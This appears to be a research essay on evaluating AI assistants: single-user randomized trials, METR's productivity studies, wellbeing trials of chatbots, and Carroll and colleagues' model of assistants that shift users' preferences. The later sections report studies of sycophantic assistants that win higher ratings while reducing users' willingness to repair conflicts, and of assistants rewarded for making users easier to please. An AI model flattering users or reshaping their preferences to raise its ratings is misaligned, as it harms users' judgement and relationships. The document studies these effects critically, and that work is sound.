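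The order in which the user tries assistants A and B can bias the comparison. Suppose her scores rise by 0.1 marks a day whichever assistant she uses, because she is getting better at studying. If she uses A for eight days and then B for eight, the B days come eight days later on average, so B looks 0.8 marks better even if the assistants are equally good. If she alternates and always starts with A, B still looks 0.1 marks better. Tossing a coin for each pair of days to decide which assistant goes first removes this advantage on average. It also stops her from saving B for the evenings when she feels alert.

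**Blinding.** Patients in a drug trial usually don't know which pill they are taking, but the nurse will recognise the assistants by their style. According to Konigorski and colleagues, an unblinded trial can still give an unbiased estimate, but the treatment then includes the person's knowledge of what she is getting.

This matters less for one user than for a population. Konigorski and colleagues imagine a patient who does better on blue pills because she likes blue. That benefit is real for her and may well last, though doctors shouldn't recommend blue pills to everyone. Similarly, if the nurse works harder with B because she trusts it, she will still get that benefit after the trial, unless she is only enthusiastic because B is new. The tutor, at least, can mark the quizzes without knowing which assistant the nurse used.

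**Gaps between periods.** Carryover is an effect of one treatment period that lasts into the next. Suppose B raises the quiz score by δ on the day she uses it, and a fraction c of that gain lasts one more day. With random order within pairs, the average measured difference is

δ × (1 − c/2)

If 40% of the benefit carries over, the trial will on average understate the benefit by 20%, because some A days follow B days and keep part of the gain. Doctors deal with this by leaving a gap without treatment, called a washout. Where stopping treatment would be harmful or unpopular, they start the new treatment at once and ignore the first measurements. The nurse could use three-day periods and discard the first day of each, but the trial would then take 48 days.

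Carryover occurs with assistants because the user learns and because the assistant may store what happened in earlier sessions. An evaluator can prevent carryover from stored memories by giving each assistant a separate account and restoring the same memories before every session. But this also prevents memory from building up, which may be the feature the user is paying for. To test assistants whose memory has already built up, she could use both for a month, save what each has stored, and start the trial from those copies.

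The nurse can't be reset between days, so if B's questions teach her to quiz herself, she will do so on A's days too, and A will look better than it is. Giving each day a new topic keeps facts about one drug from helping much with the next, but a better way of studying still helps with every topic.

**The stopping rule.** The nurse and the evaluator agree in advance to stop after eight pairs, whatever the scores look like.

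### Analysing eight pairs of days

Suppose the trial produces these scores.

| Pair | First day | Score with A | Score with B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| 2 | A | 6.5 | 7 | +0.5 |
| 3 | A | 5.5 | 7 | +1.5 |
| 4 | B | 7.5 | 7 | −0.5 |
| 5 | B | 5.5 | 7.5 | +2 |
| 6 | A | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| 7 | B | 7 | 7.5 | +0.5 |
| 8 | A | 6.5 | 7.5 | +1 |

The differences add up to 7, so B's average advantage is 0.875 marks. To see whether luck could explain this, we assume that the choice of assistant makes no difference. The nurse would have got the same score each day whichever one she used, and the coin would have decided only which score went under A and which under B. If the coin for a pair had landed the other way, that pair's difference would have had the same size and the opposite sign.

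Eight coins can land in 2⁸ = 256 equally likely ways. The evaluator works out the average difference for each and counts how many are at least as far from zero as 0.875. There are eight:

- one in which all eight differences are positive
- three in which only one of the half-mark differences is negative, including the actual result
- the mirror images of these four, in which A wins by as much.

The p-value is therefore 8/256, or about 0.03. If the assistants were equivalent, a gap at least this large would arise about 3% of the time. This sign-flip test doesn't assume that the data follow a bell curve, because the evaluator knows the exact probabilities of the coin flips.

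With five pairs, the coins can land in only 32 ways. Even if B won every time, p would be 2/32, or 0.0625, because the test also counts the opposite result, so a five-pair trial cannot reach the usual threshold of 0.05. A six-pair trial can, but only with the most extreme result.

The size of an effect can still be uncertain when the p-value is small. A conventional 95% interval for B's advantage runs from about 0.25 to 1.5 marks, so the benefit could be trivial or large. The nurse's differences have a standard deviation of 0.74, so she would need about 20 pairs, or 40 days, for an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of half a mark.

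Piccininni and colleagues show that a simple difference in averages is unbiased when each score depends only on that day's treatment, the person's fixed characteristics and unrelated daily noise. Further assumptions are needed if there are trends or carryover, or if scores influence later scores. When the assistants are equivalent, carryover can't cause a false positive in the sign-flip test, because there is no difference to carry over. But when they differ, it distorts the estimate of how much better B is.

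The evaluator should also write down the analysis method before the trial. Daza recounts an eight-period trial that he and his colleagues ran on themselves to see whether a short night's sleep raises blood glucose. Each period was one short or normal night followed by two recovery nights. Only one participant produced enough data. The first analysis found a small increase, with p = 0.023. After the researchers adjusted the statistical model, other factors explained most of the variation and the p-value was 0.66. The adjusted model may well be better, but someone free to choose between the two after seeing the results could report either answer.

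### Looking at the results early

The nurse will probably want to know how the trial is going. *Anytime-valid inference in N-of-1 trials* (Malenica, Guo and colleagues, 2023) points out that people who enter scores for weeks without feedback may lose interest, and that an early look could also end a trial sooner if one treatment is clearly better. But each look is another chance for luck to produce a significant result. If an evaluator tests at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the overall chance of a false positive is about 14%. With ten looks it is about 19%.

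Older methods for trials on groups deal with this by scheduling the checks in advance and requiring stronger evidence at each one, or at least at the early ones. Malenica and colleagues instead calculate a confidence sequence, a series of ranges with a 95% probability of all containing the true effect, however often anyone checks.

A simpler version of the idea uses imaginary money. The nurse starts with 50p on A and 50p on B. After each pair of days, the stake on the winner grows by half and the stake on the loser shrinks by half. If the assistants are equivalent, this is a fair game, and the chance that the total ever reaches £20 is at most one in 20, even if she checks it every night for years. She can therefore stop and declare a winner if the total reaches £20.

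B won seven of her eight pairs, which brings the total to £4.28. Four more wins in a row would take it past £20, so she could stop after twelve pairs at the earliest. Being free to look at the results along the way therefore requires at least four extra pairs, partly because this version ignores how large each win was. If she sees that B is ahead, she may also try harder on B's days, so it is better for the evaluator to look and not tell her.

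An evaluator comparing three or more assistants can use early results to decide which one to test next. Konigorski and colleagues describe adaptive trials in which the evaluator estimates, after each block, the probability that each treatment is the best, then picks the next treatment at random according to those probabilities. The user soon spends few evenings on weak assistants. The sign-flip count above no longer applies, because the later choices are not fair coin tosses.

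### When the effect can't be undone

Switching back and forth between A and B works only if the effect of each wears off. If the nurse learns to calculate drip rates while using B, she can't unlearn it to see what A would have done. Daza notes that psychologists and educators often face this problem and use single-case designs with a few long phases, typically a baseline without the treatment followed by a phase with it, and many measurements in each.

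The nurse might do ten drip-rate calculations a day, first on her own and then with coaching from B. Her scores will probably rise, but they might have risen from practice alone. To help separate the two effects, the evaluator can pick the day coaching starts at random from 20 possible days. Afterwards, the evaluator calculates how much higher her average score was after that day than before it, and repeats the calculation for the other 19 days as if coaching had begun then. If the true date gives the biggest increase, p = 1/20, because with practice alone a randomly chosen date would have a 1 in 20 chance of doing so.

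She can strengthen the evidence by tracking a second skill, such as spotting drug interactions, with its own random start date for coaching. If each skill improves only when B begins to coach it, practice is an unlikely explanation. This works best with skills that have little in common, because otherwise coaching in one will improve the other before B begins to coach it.

Phase designs are better at showing that an assistant helped than at showing which of two helped more. To compare A and B, the nurse would need eight pairs of equally difficult skills, and would flip a coin for each pair to decide which assistant teaches which skill. Few people have that many suitable pairs of skills to learn.

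### Learning from other users' trials

An estimate from sixteen days is imprecise, and an unusually high one is more likely to owe something to good luck than to bad. If other users have run the same trial, the evaluator can use their results to correct for this. Suppose B's average advantage across users is 0.2 marks, and users' true effects vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.3. The combined estimate for the nurse is

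estimate = 0.2 + w × (0.875 − 0.2), where w = 0.3² / (0.3² + s²)

and s is the standard error of her own average, here 0.74/√8 or about 0.26. That makes w about 0.57 and the estimate 0.58 marks, with a 95% range of roughly 0.2 to 1.0. Statisticians call this partial pooling, or shrinkage. Her own data count for more as they accumulate. After 32 pairs with the same average and spread, the estimate would be about 0.77, while someone who gave up after two pairs would get an estimate based mostly on other people.

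The calculation assumes that nothing known beforehand sets the nurse apart from the rest of the group. If the others are full-time students who study in the mornings, their average may pull her estimate in the wrong direction. The evaluator should therefore report both 0.875 and 0.58, and say who the other users were.

### METR's trial of software developers

The research organisation METR has used within-person randomisation to study AI assistance at work. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large public software projects and had worked on them for five years on average. Each programmer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether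 the programmer could use AI for that task.

The programmers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, for $150 an hour. On the 136 tasks where they could use AI, they could choose any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported their own times.

Listing the tasks before the coin toss was important. Earlier studies had counted lines of code or finished pieces of work, and AI can raise both counts without more work getting done, by writing wordier code or encouraging people to split a job into smaller parts.

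To allow for some tasks being harder than others, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + error

where T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the programmer could use it and 0 otherwise, and F is the forecast without AI. The percentage change due to AI is e^β − 1. Because the programmers made their forecasts before the coin toss, using them as a measure of difficulty can't bias the result. It did change the estimate considerably. The raw averages suggested that AI made tasks take 34% longer, but the tasks with AI happened to be ones that programmers had expected to take longer anyway. After the adjustment, the figure was 19%.

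| | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) |

The programmers misjudged AI's overall effect, but their forecasts of how long tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, and AI didn't slow them down on the tasks where they had expected it to help most. A user may therefore be able to tell where an assistant helps more or less and still be wrong about whether it helps overall.

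The recordings suggest that the extra time went to writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. Programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when they used AI. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. If they value ease more than speed, an assistant that slows them down may still serve them well.

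The trial had weaknesses that a trial on one user would share. The programmers knew when they were using AI, and several said that being in a study sometimes led them to overuse it. They also chose the order of their tasks after the coin toss, so they could have saved the tasks with AI, or those without it, for when they had more energy. Becker and colleagues found no sign that they did, but couldn't rule it out. The slowdown was almost the same whether times came from the recordings or from the programmers' own reports. Leaving out each programmer's first eight tasks with AI also made little difference, so basic inexperience probably didn't cause the slowdown.

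Becker and colleagues estimate that AI slowed down 75% of the programmers, but individual results are very uncertain because each programmer completed only about 15 tasks. If each programmer's times varied as much as the group's, one with a measured slowdown of 19% would have a 95% interval from roughly 36% faster to 121% slower. That programmer would need about 246 tasks, or nearly 500 hours of work, to measure their own slowdown as precisely as the study measured the group's. The study covered experts working on large, familiar projects with the AI of early 2025, and Becker and colleagues warn against extending the result to other settings.

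### When people won't work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, using newer tools, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning programmers and 4% less for the new ones. The confidence intervals for the change in time, −38% to +9% and −15% to +9% respectively, both include zero.

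The programmers had probably become faster with AI, but METR (2026) calls the data an unreliable signal of how much faster. More people than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. The drop in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also put some off. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One programmer didn't finish any of the tasks that the coin toss had assigned to be done without AI.

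This is selection bias again. Suppose all of a programmer's tasks take an hour without AI, and AI halves the time for 40% of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 20% of the total time. If the programmer withholds half of the tasks where AI helps, the measured saving will be only 12.5%. Tossing a coin for each submitted task makes the comparison among those tasks fair, but doesn't affect which tasks people submit.

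Time became harder to measure because some programmers worked on something else while an AI agent, a program that carries out a task on its own, finished the first job. People also take on different work once they have AI. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) distinguishes the time saved on old tasks, the time saved on new tasks and the increase in the value of what people do. For example, an assistant might write the nurse 50 practice cases in a minute, when writing them herself would have taken a weekend. The cases would be worth less to her than a weekend of her time, because she would never have written them without the assistant.

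*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's informal reanalysis of the second experiment, used partial pooling to estimate how much time each programmer saved. The average was 7%, and the largest individual estimate was 25%. TFD gives no margins of error, so the 25% may partly reflect luck, and the reanalysis can't account for the people and tasks missing from the experiment.

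METR is considering several other designs, including shorter experiments with higher pay and experiments in which each person works either entirely with AI or entirely without it. The second design would stop people from withholding particular tasks, but would probably make recruitment harder. It also couldn't show how AI affects any one person, since nobody would work both ways.

Comparing two assistants avoids much of the problem, because nobody has to go without one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. All of them had eight hours to make the same piece of software run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Because the task was fixed, participants also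 couldn't choose work that suited the AI. But a person can do a fixed task for the first time only once, so this design can compare assistants across a group but not for one particular person.

The nurse's trial is partly protected in the same way because she has an assistant every evening. She might still be tempted to postpone a difficult topic when the coin toss assigns her the assistant she trusts less, so the tutor should set the dates of all sixteen quizzes before the first toss.

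## Comparing satisfaction with wellbeing over weeks

The nurse can switch assistants every evening because quiz scores can change within an hour. Loneliness, mood and friendships change over weeks, so researchers usually study them by following hundreds of people and comparing group averages. Some of these trials also recorded how much people liked or used the assistant, so we can check whether satisfied users were better off. Often they weren't, though the result depended on what the researchers asked them.

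### Liking a friendly assistant

An assistant can earn good ratings by acting like a friend. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied how that affects people in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They had 2,028 UK adults talk to a version of Llama for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They controlled the model's friendliness with a steering vector, a pattern they could add to or subtract from its internal activity. Adding the vector made the model joke, express emotion and show interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. Each participant talked to a model steered at one of five strengths.

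After each conversation, participants rated the model from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions had fallen and ratings of the cold ones had risen. A one-day test would have overestimated how much people go on enjoying a friendly assistant.

Participants became more attached even as their enjoyment declined. Each week they reported how sad they felt when conversations ended. Sadness was about 6 points higher with the warm versions and rose over the month, mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. People who had talked to a warm version also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future.

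Participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social ties and general wellbeing before and after the month-long trial, and the researchers combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health. Average emotional health was the same with the warm and cold versions. The 95% interval was 0.05 standard deviations either way, which rules out all but a tiny average effect. The difference in social health was also not significant.

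The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or UK policy. At first, participants rated the personal conversations about 4 points higher. After a month, the people who had discussed personal matters had emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who had discussed policy.

Ratings of helpfulness were a better guide to wellbeing than ratings of pleasantness. Participants found the warm versions no more helpful than the cold ones, and they found personal conversations about 4 points less helpful than political ones. Both results are consistent with the questionnaires. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that an evaluator who can ask only one question should ask whether the assistant helped rather than whether it was pleasant.

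Time spent with an assistant is harder to interpret. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The team, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or free conversation. Participants spent the most time with the expressive voice, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. But in the revised paper, the researchers report no significant effect of the assigned conditions on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

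The first version, from March 2025, reported that voice users ended up slightly less lonely than text users who spent the same time with ChatGPT. Matching people on time partly undoes the randomisation, because the voices themselves made people talk longer. At six minutes a day, for example, it compares ordinary users of the expressive voice with unusually keen text users.

People who chose to use ChatGPT more finished the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, whichever version they had. Heavy use may have caused this, or a bad month may have made some people both lonelier and keener to talk. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that doesn't rule out the second explanation.

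### What flattery does to people

Users' approval of conversations that could distort their judgement doesn't show what happens to them afterwards. Cheng and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes experiments on advice about personal conflicts. Compared with people who received franker advice, those who received sycophantic advice were less willing to try to repair the conflict, but they rated the answers higher, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

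Asking users about quality was no more reliable here than asking them about enjoyment. The sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view, and users can easily overlook this omission. The experiments measured what people intended to do, so some may have made up with the other person anyway.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,075 participants, including a three-week experiment with a sample representative of the US population. By the end of the three weeks, people using a sycophantic assistant were nearly as likely to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their social lives offline. Yet when participants could choose among styles of answer, most chose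 the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

Satisfaction with one's friends is also a rating, so it may have fallen because participants' friendships got worse, or because friends who sometimes disagree compared badly with an assistant that rarely does.

### Following an assistant's advice

Acting on advice takes more commitment than giving it a high rating. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK's AI Security Institute had 2,302 people talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies.

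Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed advice from the conversation, but so did 59.5% of the control group, who had chatted about hobbies. Worryingly, people were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as advice with trivial ones.

The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood, health and life satisfaction into one wellbeing score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the hobby group, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. The researchers also asked at follow-up whether the advice had made people feel better, and the two groups gave similar answers. The high rate of following the advice was therefore little evidence of benefit, while the answers to the delayed question were consistent with the wellbeing score.

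People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, but the same was true in the hobby group. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to change something may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

GPT-4o could read the personal details and questionnaire answers of half the people who discussed a problem. These people followed its advice slightly more often than those with the unpersonalised version (77.7% compared with 73.6%) and had slightly higher wellbeing at the follow-up. But their wellbeing was about the same as the hobby group's. The researchers think the personal information probably offset a negative effect of discussing problems rather than adding a benefit.

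In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory of earlier conversations had no effect on enjoyment or health, although participants clearly noticed it. Akbulut and colleagues didn't report a general wellbeing score in their five-day trial. The nearest measure was self-efficacy, a person's confidence in their own abilities, and personalisation didn't change it. Closeness to the assistant, like the usefulness ratings, grew every day with or without personalisation.

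Akbulut and colleagues did find one difference outside the conversations. After five days of advice from an assistant that either had no memory or remembered previous sessions, people were less comfortable asking other people for advice. Those whose assistant used a survey profile were as comfortable as before asking friends and experts. The researchers speculate that an assistant that recalls yesterday's conversation resembles a friend, while one that uses a file of facts is obviously a machine. If so, two assistants with equally good information about the nurse could affect her friendships differently.

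### Going without an assistant

In most of these trials everyone used AI, so the trials can't show how users would have fared without it. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Software on their computers blocked more than thirty assistants. Participants had been using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and 84% used it mainly to get things done, not for company.

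These people had chosen to use ChatGPT daily, which is usually good evidence of satisfaction. When they stopped using it, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The two-week group also saw more people in person, felt better supported, and worked about as much as before. Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an assistant. Emotional state and general wellbeing didn't change significantly.

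The difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations two weeks after the trial ended, although only 442 of the 625 people answered that survey. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from stopping, but people who had used it for more minutes a day didn't, which is some reason to doubt that long hours caused the loneliness in the trial by Fang and colleagues.

A two-week trial could miss harms that take months to develop. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Three-quarters of the 439 were still using it. People who used it heavily at first tended to remain heavy users, and continued heavy use was associated with lower wellbeing, mainly because those users spent less time with other people.

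The association is weak. Use one standard deviation above average was associated, through less time with other people, with wellbeing only about 0.02 standard deviations lower. The researchers also measured later use, time with other people and later wellbeing in the same survey, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from others first and then turned to Character.AI. 63% of the original participants didn't answer the second survey. Some may have dropped out because the service was harming them, or because they no longer needed it, so their absence could have changed the result in either direction.

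### Tools built to improve wellbeing

Two trials of purpose-built tools had better results. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Flourish, an app whose chatbot asks how the user feels and then suggests an activity, such as keeping a journal or complimenting a friend. The researchers randomly assigned 486 students at three US colleges to the app or a waiting list. After six weeks, students with the app reported more positive feelings than those on the waiting list, by 0.33 standard deviations. They also improved slightly on loneliness, belonging and resilience, but not on depression, anxiety or stress.

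The evidence for each gain is modest, with p-values between about 0.02 and 0.05 across a long list of outcomes. Three of the researchers have ties to the company that makes the app. 58% of users mentioned, in their own words, an improvement in their wellbeing, so satisfaction and wellbeing agreed here, at least on the positive measures.

Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, tested a single session of about 20 minutes with a chatbot called overit. It looks for a painful belief, such as "I'm not good enough", and questions the evidence for it. Ordinary chatbots tend to agree with users, so the researchers designed this one to challenge them. They randomly assigned 254 adults to the chatbot or to surveys alone. A week later, distress on a 16-question scale had fallen by 9.2 points with the chatbot and 3.7 points without it. After about a month the reductions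 were 9.8 and 7.3 points, so much of the advantage had gone as the survey-only group recovered by themselves. A third of participants dropped out before the one-week survey.

### What the comparison groups did

These tools may work better than general assistants because they encourage people to go back to their friends or dispute their negative beliefs. But the trials also compared them with alternatives that were easier to beat, which could explain the difference.

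| | Length | What the comparison group did | Average result for wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Talked to colder versions of the model | No difference |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Used ChatGPT in another way | No significant difference |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2–3 weeks | Talked to the model about hobbies | No lasting difference |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks | Gave up AI for one day | Less lonely without AI, otherwise no significant difference |
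| Zhang and colleagues | About a year | No comparison group | Slightly lower with continued heavy use |
| Cachia and colleagues | 6 weeks | Waited for the app | Small gains |
| Menzel and colleagues | 1 week, then a month | Filled in surveys | Less distress |

Both trials that report a benefit compared the tool with nothing, so the measured benefit includes the effects of everything that comes with using it, such as attention, time to reflect and the expectation of feeling better. If the comparison group talks to an AI too, those effects cancel out, but so does any benefit that all such conversations share. Advice and a chat about hobbies could therefore both have helped, even though advice was found to be no better. A trial that gave half the students Flourish and the other half an ordinary assistant, for the same number of minutes a week, would be more informative than either design.

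Expectations can also bias self-reports in either direction. A student given a wellbeing app may expect to feel better, and someone paid to give up ChatGPT may expect to enjoy talking with people more. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial each used only one version of the model, so they had less reason to expect a particular effect, which makes the trial's null result more convincing.

The choice of model affects the size of the effects more than it affects the comparison between satisfaction and wellbeing. Two of the trials used GPT-4o, and Kirk and colleagues used a model much smaller than the leading ones of the time. Luettgau and colleagues point out that their assistant had only a few facts about each person, whereas commercial assistants can draw on hundreds of conversations. They expect personalisation to have a larger effect on whether people follow advice in ordinary use. Nobody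 has yet measured wellbeing over months with an assistant that has that much information about its user.

### What an average says about one user

An average effect on wellbeing, like an average rating, can be near zero because some people's gains cancel out other people's losses. If a tool shifts everyone by the same amount, people's changes should vary as much with the tool as without it. In the break-up trial, the standard deviation of these changes was 9.3 points with the chatbot and 6.6 without it, so some users probably gained a lot more than others.

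It is tempting to work out from this how many people the chatbot harmed, meaning that their distress fell by less than it would have done without it. The average benefit was 5.6 points. If individual benefits follow a bell curve and have nothing to do with how people would have recovered on their own, their standard deviation is

√(9.34² − 6.58²) ≈ 6.6 points

and about 20% of people would have been better off without the chatbot. But nobody observes the same person both with and without it, so that assumption can't be tested. Under other assumptions that fit the same averages and spreads, the share ranges from about 2% to 36%. The trial is good evidence that overit helps on average and says little about how many people it sets back.

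People's accounts also differ. When Zhao and colleagues asked participants how two weeks without AI had affected their social lives, 42% of the answers described an improvement, 42% little or no change, and 9% a mixed or worse experience. An effect of 0.10 standard deviations is also small compared with the differences between people. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had given up AI for two weeks would be less lonely only about 53% of the time.

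Kirk and colleagues tried to classify individuals by whether their enjoyment of the model and their sadness at parting rose or fell over the month. For 23.0% of participants, sadness rose while enjoyment fell, which the researchers regard as a sign of dependency.

There are two reasons to be cautious about that figure. Sadness rose for 68% of participants and enjoyment fell for 41%, so if the changes were independent, 28% would show both, which is more than the trial found. Sorting people by the direction of a trend also categorizes those whose ratings only fluctuated randomly. The comparison between groups is more reliable because random fluctuation affects them all. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed both changes. When the conversations were also personal, it was one more for every 11.

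### Measuring change in one person

The nurse might want to know whether her own wellbeing has changed since she started using assistant B. She scored 60 on a questionnaire before she began and scores 52 a month later. Part of any score is error, since she might have answered a little differently on another day, and psychotherapy researchers allow for this with the reliable change index:

index = (second score − first score) / (SD × √(2(1 − r)))

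SD is the standard deviation of scores in the population. The reliability r is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than error. An index beyond 1.96 in either direction would occur about 5% of the time if nothing had changed.

With a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.85, the calculation goes as follows.

1. The variance of the scores is 10², or 100, and 15% of it is error, so the error variance of one score is 15.
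2. A change involves two scores, each with its own error, so its error variance is 30.
3. The square root of 30 is about 5.5, the standard error of a change.
4. Multiplying by 1.96 gives about 10.7 points.

The nurse's drop of 8 points gives an index of −1.46, so it could easily be measurement error. Her wellbeing may still have fallen, because the test would miss a real drop of 8 points about 69% of the time. A real drop would have to be about 15 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. By contrast, the average effect of giving up AI for two weeks on loneliness would be one point on a scale like this one.

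Repeating the questionnaire helps because errors partly average out. If she completes it k times before starting and k times afterwards, the smallest detectable change is 10.7/√k.

| Times before and after | Smallest change that stands out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7 points |
| 4 | 5.4 points |
| 9 | 3.6 points |
| 16 | 2.7 points |

She would need about 115 questionnaires before and 115 after to detect a one-point change. Many wellbeing questionnaires ask about the past two weeks, and completing 230 of those would take nearly nine years. The table's figures also hold only if her errors are unrelated to each other and nothing else in her life changes, and neither is likely over several months.

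A reliable change can also have nothing to do with the assistant. Luettgau and colleagues found that symptoms of depression or anxiety rose by at least two points on two short questionnaires for about 6–8% of people in every group, including the one that discussed hobbies. If one of those people had blamed the advice, the trial could not have shown whether they were right.

People who start using an assistant at a low point also tend to improve whether or not it helps them. If the average score is 60 and the nurse scores 45, part of the gap is probably chance. With a reliability of 0.85, her expected next score is about 47 even if nothing has changed. Fang and colleagues saw this pattern in their trial, where people who began with high loneliness tended to finish with lower scores.

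She could learn more by keeping a daily diary of whom she saw and for how long, which would give her 14 data points in a fortnight instead of one. The trials by Zhao and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues both link lower loneliness or higher wellbeing to time spent with other people. Alternating fortnights with and without an assistant probably wouldn't work, because the benefit of stopping seems to last into the following weeks. She could instead keep the diary for two months and start a two-week break on a randomly chosen day, as with the coaching in drip-rate calculations. Before filling in the diary each day, she should record whether the assistant helped her, so that a lonely evening doesn't affect the rating.

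## Judging an assistant that changes the user's preferences

Comparing a user's answers before and after using an assistant only works if the user judges by the same standards both times. Months of using an assistant can change those standards. A preference shift is a change in what the user wants caused by using the assistant.

Suppose a man wants an hour of music every evening and can choose between two assistants. Assistant 1 plays folk songs, which he scores 8 out of 10. It doesn't change his taste, so he still scores them 8 a year later. Assistant 2 plays free jazz, which he scores 6 at first. After ten weeks he loves it and scores it 9, but he finds folk songs dull.

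| | Folk songs (Assistant 1) | Free jazz (Assistant 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Score by his original taste | 8 | 6 |
| Score by the taste Assistant 2 produces | 5 | 9 |

The user's original taste favours Assistant 1. An evaluator who compares the user's satisfaction at the end of the year picks Assistant 2, which scores 9 to Assistant 1's 8. The user's scores are all sincere, so collecting more of them won't resolve the disagreement.

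Most people would be glad that he had discovered jazz. But the table could look the same if Assistant 2 had shown him videos about a secret world government until he believed them. Carroll and colleagues found that, in their own examples of changing preferences, a new story with the same numbers could make objectionable influence welcome. The scores alone may therefore not show which assistant served him better.

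### Whose preferences should count

Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of a program that acts step by step. The ordinary model has states of the world (s), actions (a), probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a fixed reward for each step. They add θ, the user's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how the user evaluates a step, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change θ as well as the world:

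chance of reaching the next state = T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

reward for the step = R_θ(s, a, s′)

In the music example, θ is the man's taste, and ten weeks of jazz change it. Anyone who trains or evaluates the assistant must then decide which θ to use when scoring each evening. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers, applied here to the two assistants.

| Whose preferences score the year | Assistant chosen | Main weakness |
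|---|---|---|
| Those he has each evening (real-time) | 2 | Rewards making him easier to please |
| Those he ends with (final) | 2 | Ignores what he wanted before the change |
| Those he starts with (initial) | 1 | Can hold him to tastes he would have outgrown |
| Those he would have had without the assistant (natural shifts) | 1, if his taste would have stayed the same | Gives up on improvements that need the assistant |
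| Those he has each evening, but only assistants that don't alter how his taste develops may compete (constrained) | 1 | Rules out teaching |
| Those he has now, looking one step ahead (myopic) | 1 | Can't plan a course of lessons, and may still choose clickbait |
| One set that the evaluator declares correct (privileged) | Depends on the set | Someone has to choose it |
| Every set, each of which must prefer the assistant to none (ParetoUD) | Either or neither | Often allows only doing nothing |

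The real-time answer depends on how many weeks the evaluator counts. Over T weeks, Assistant 1 earns 8T. Assistant 2 earns 6 a week for ten weeks and 9 a week afterwards, or 9T − 30 in total, so it moves ahead after 30 weeks. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for cases with two sets of preferences and a permanent change. If the average reward after the change can exceed the best average available without it, making the change always earns more over a long enough horizon. A short horizon isn't safe either, because the evaluator would count the clicks that clickbait earns today and miss the later loss of trust.

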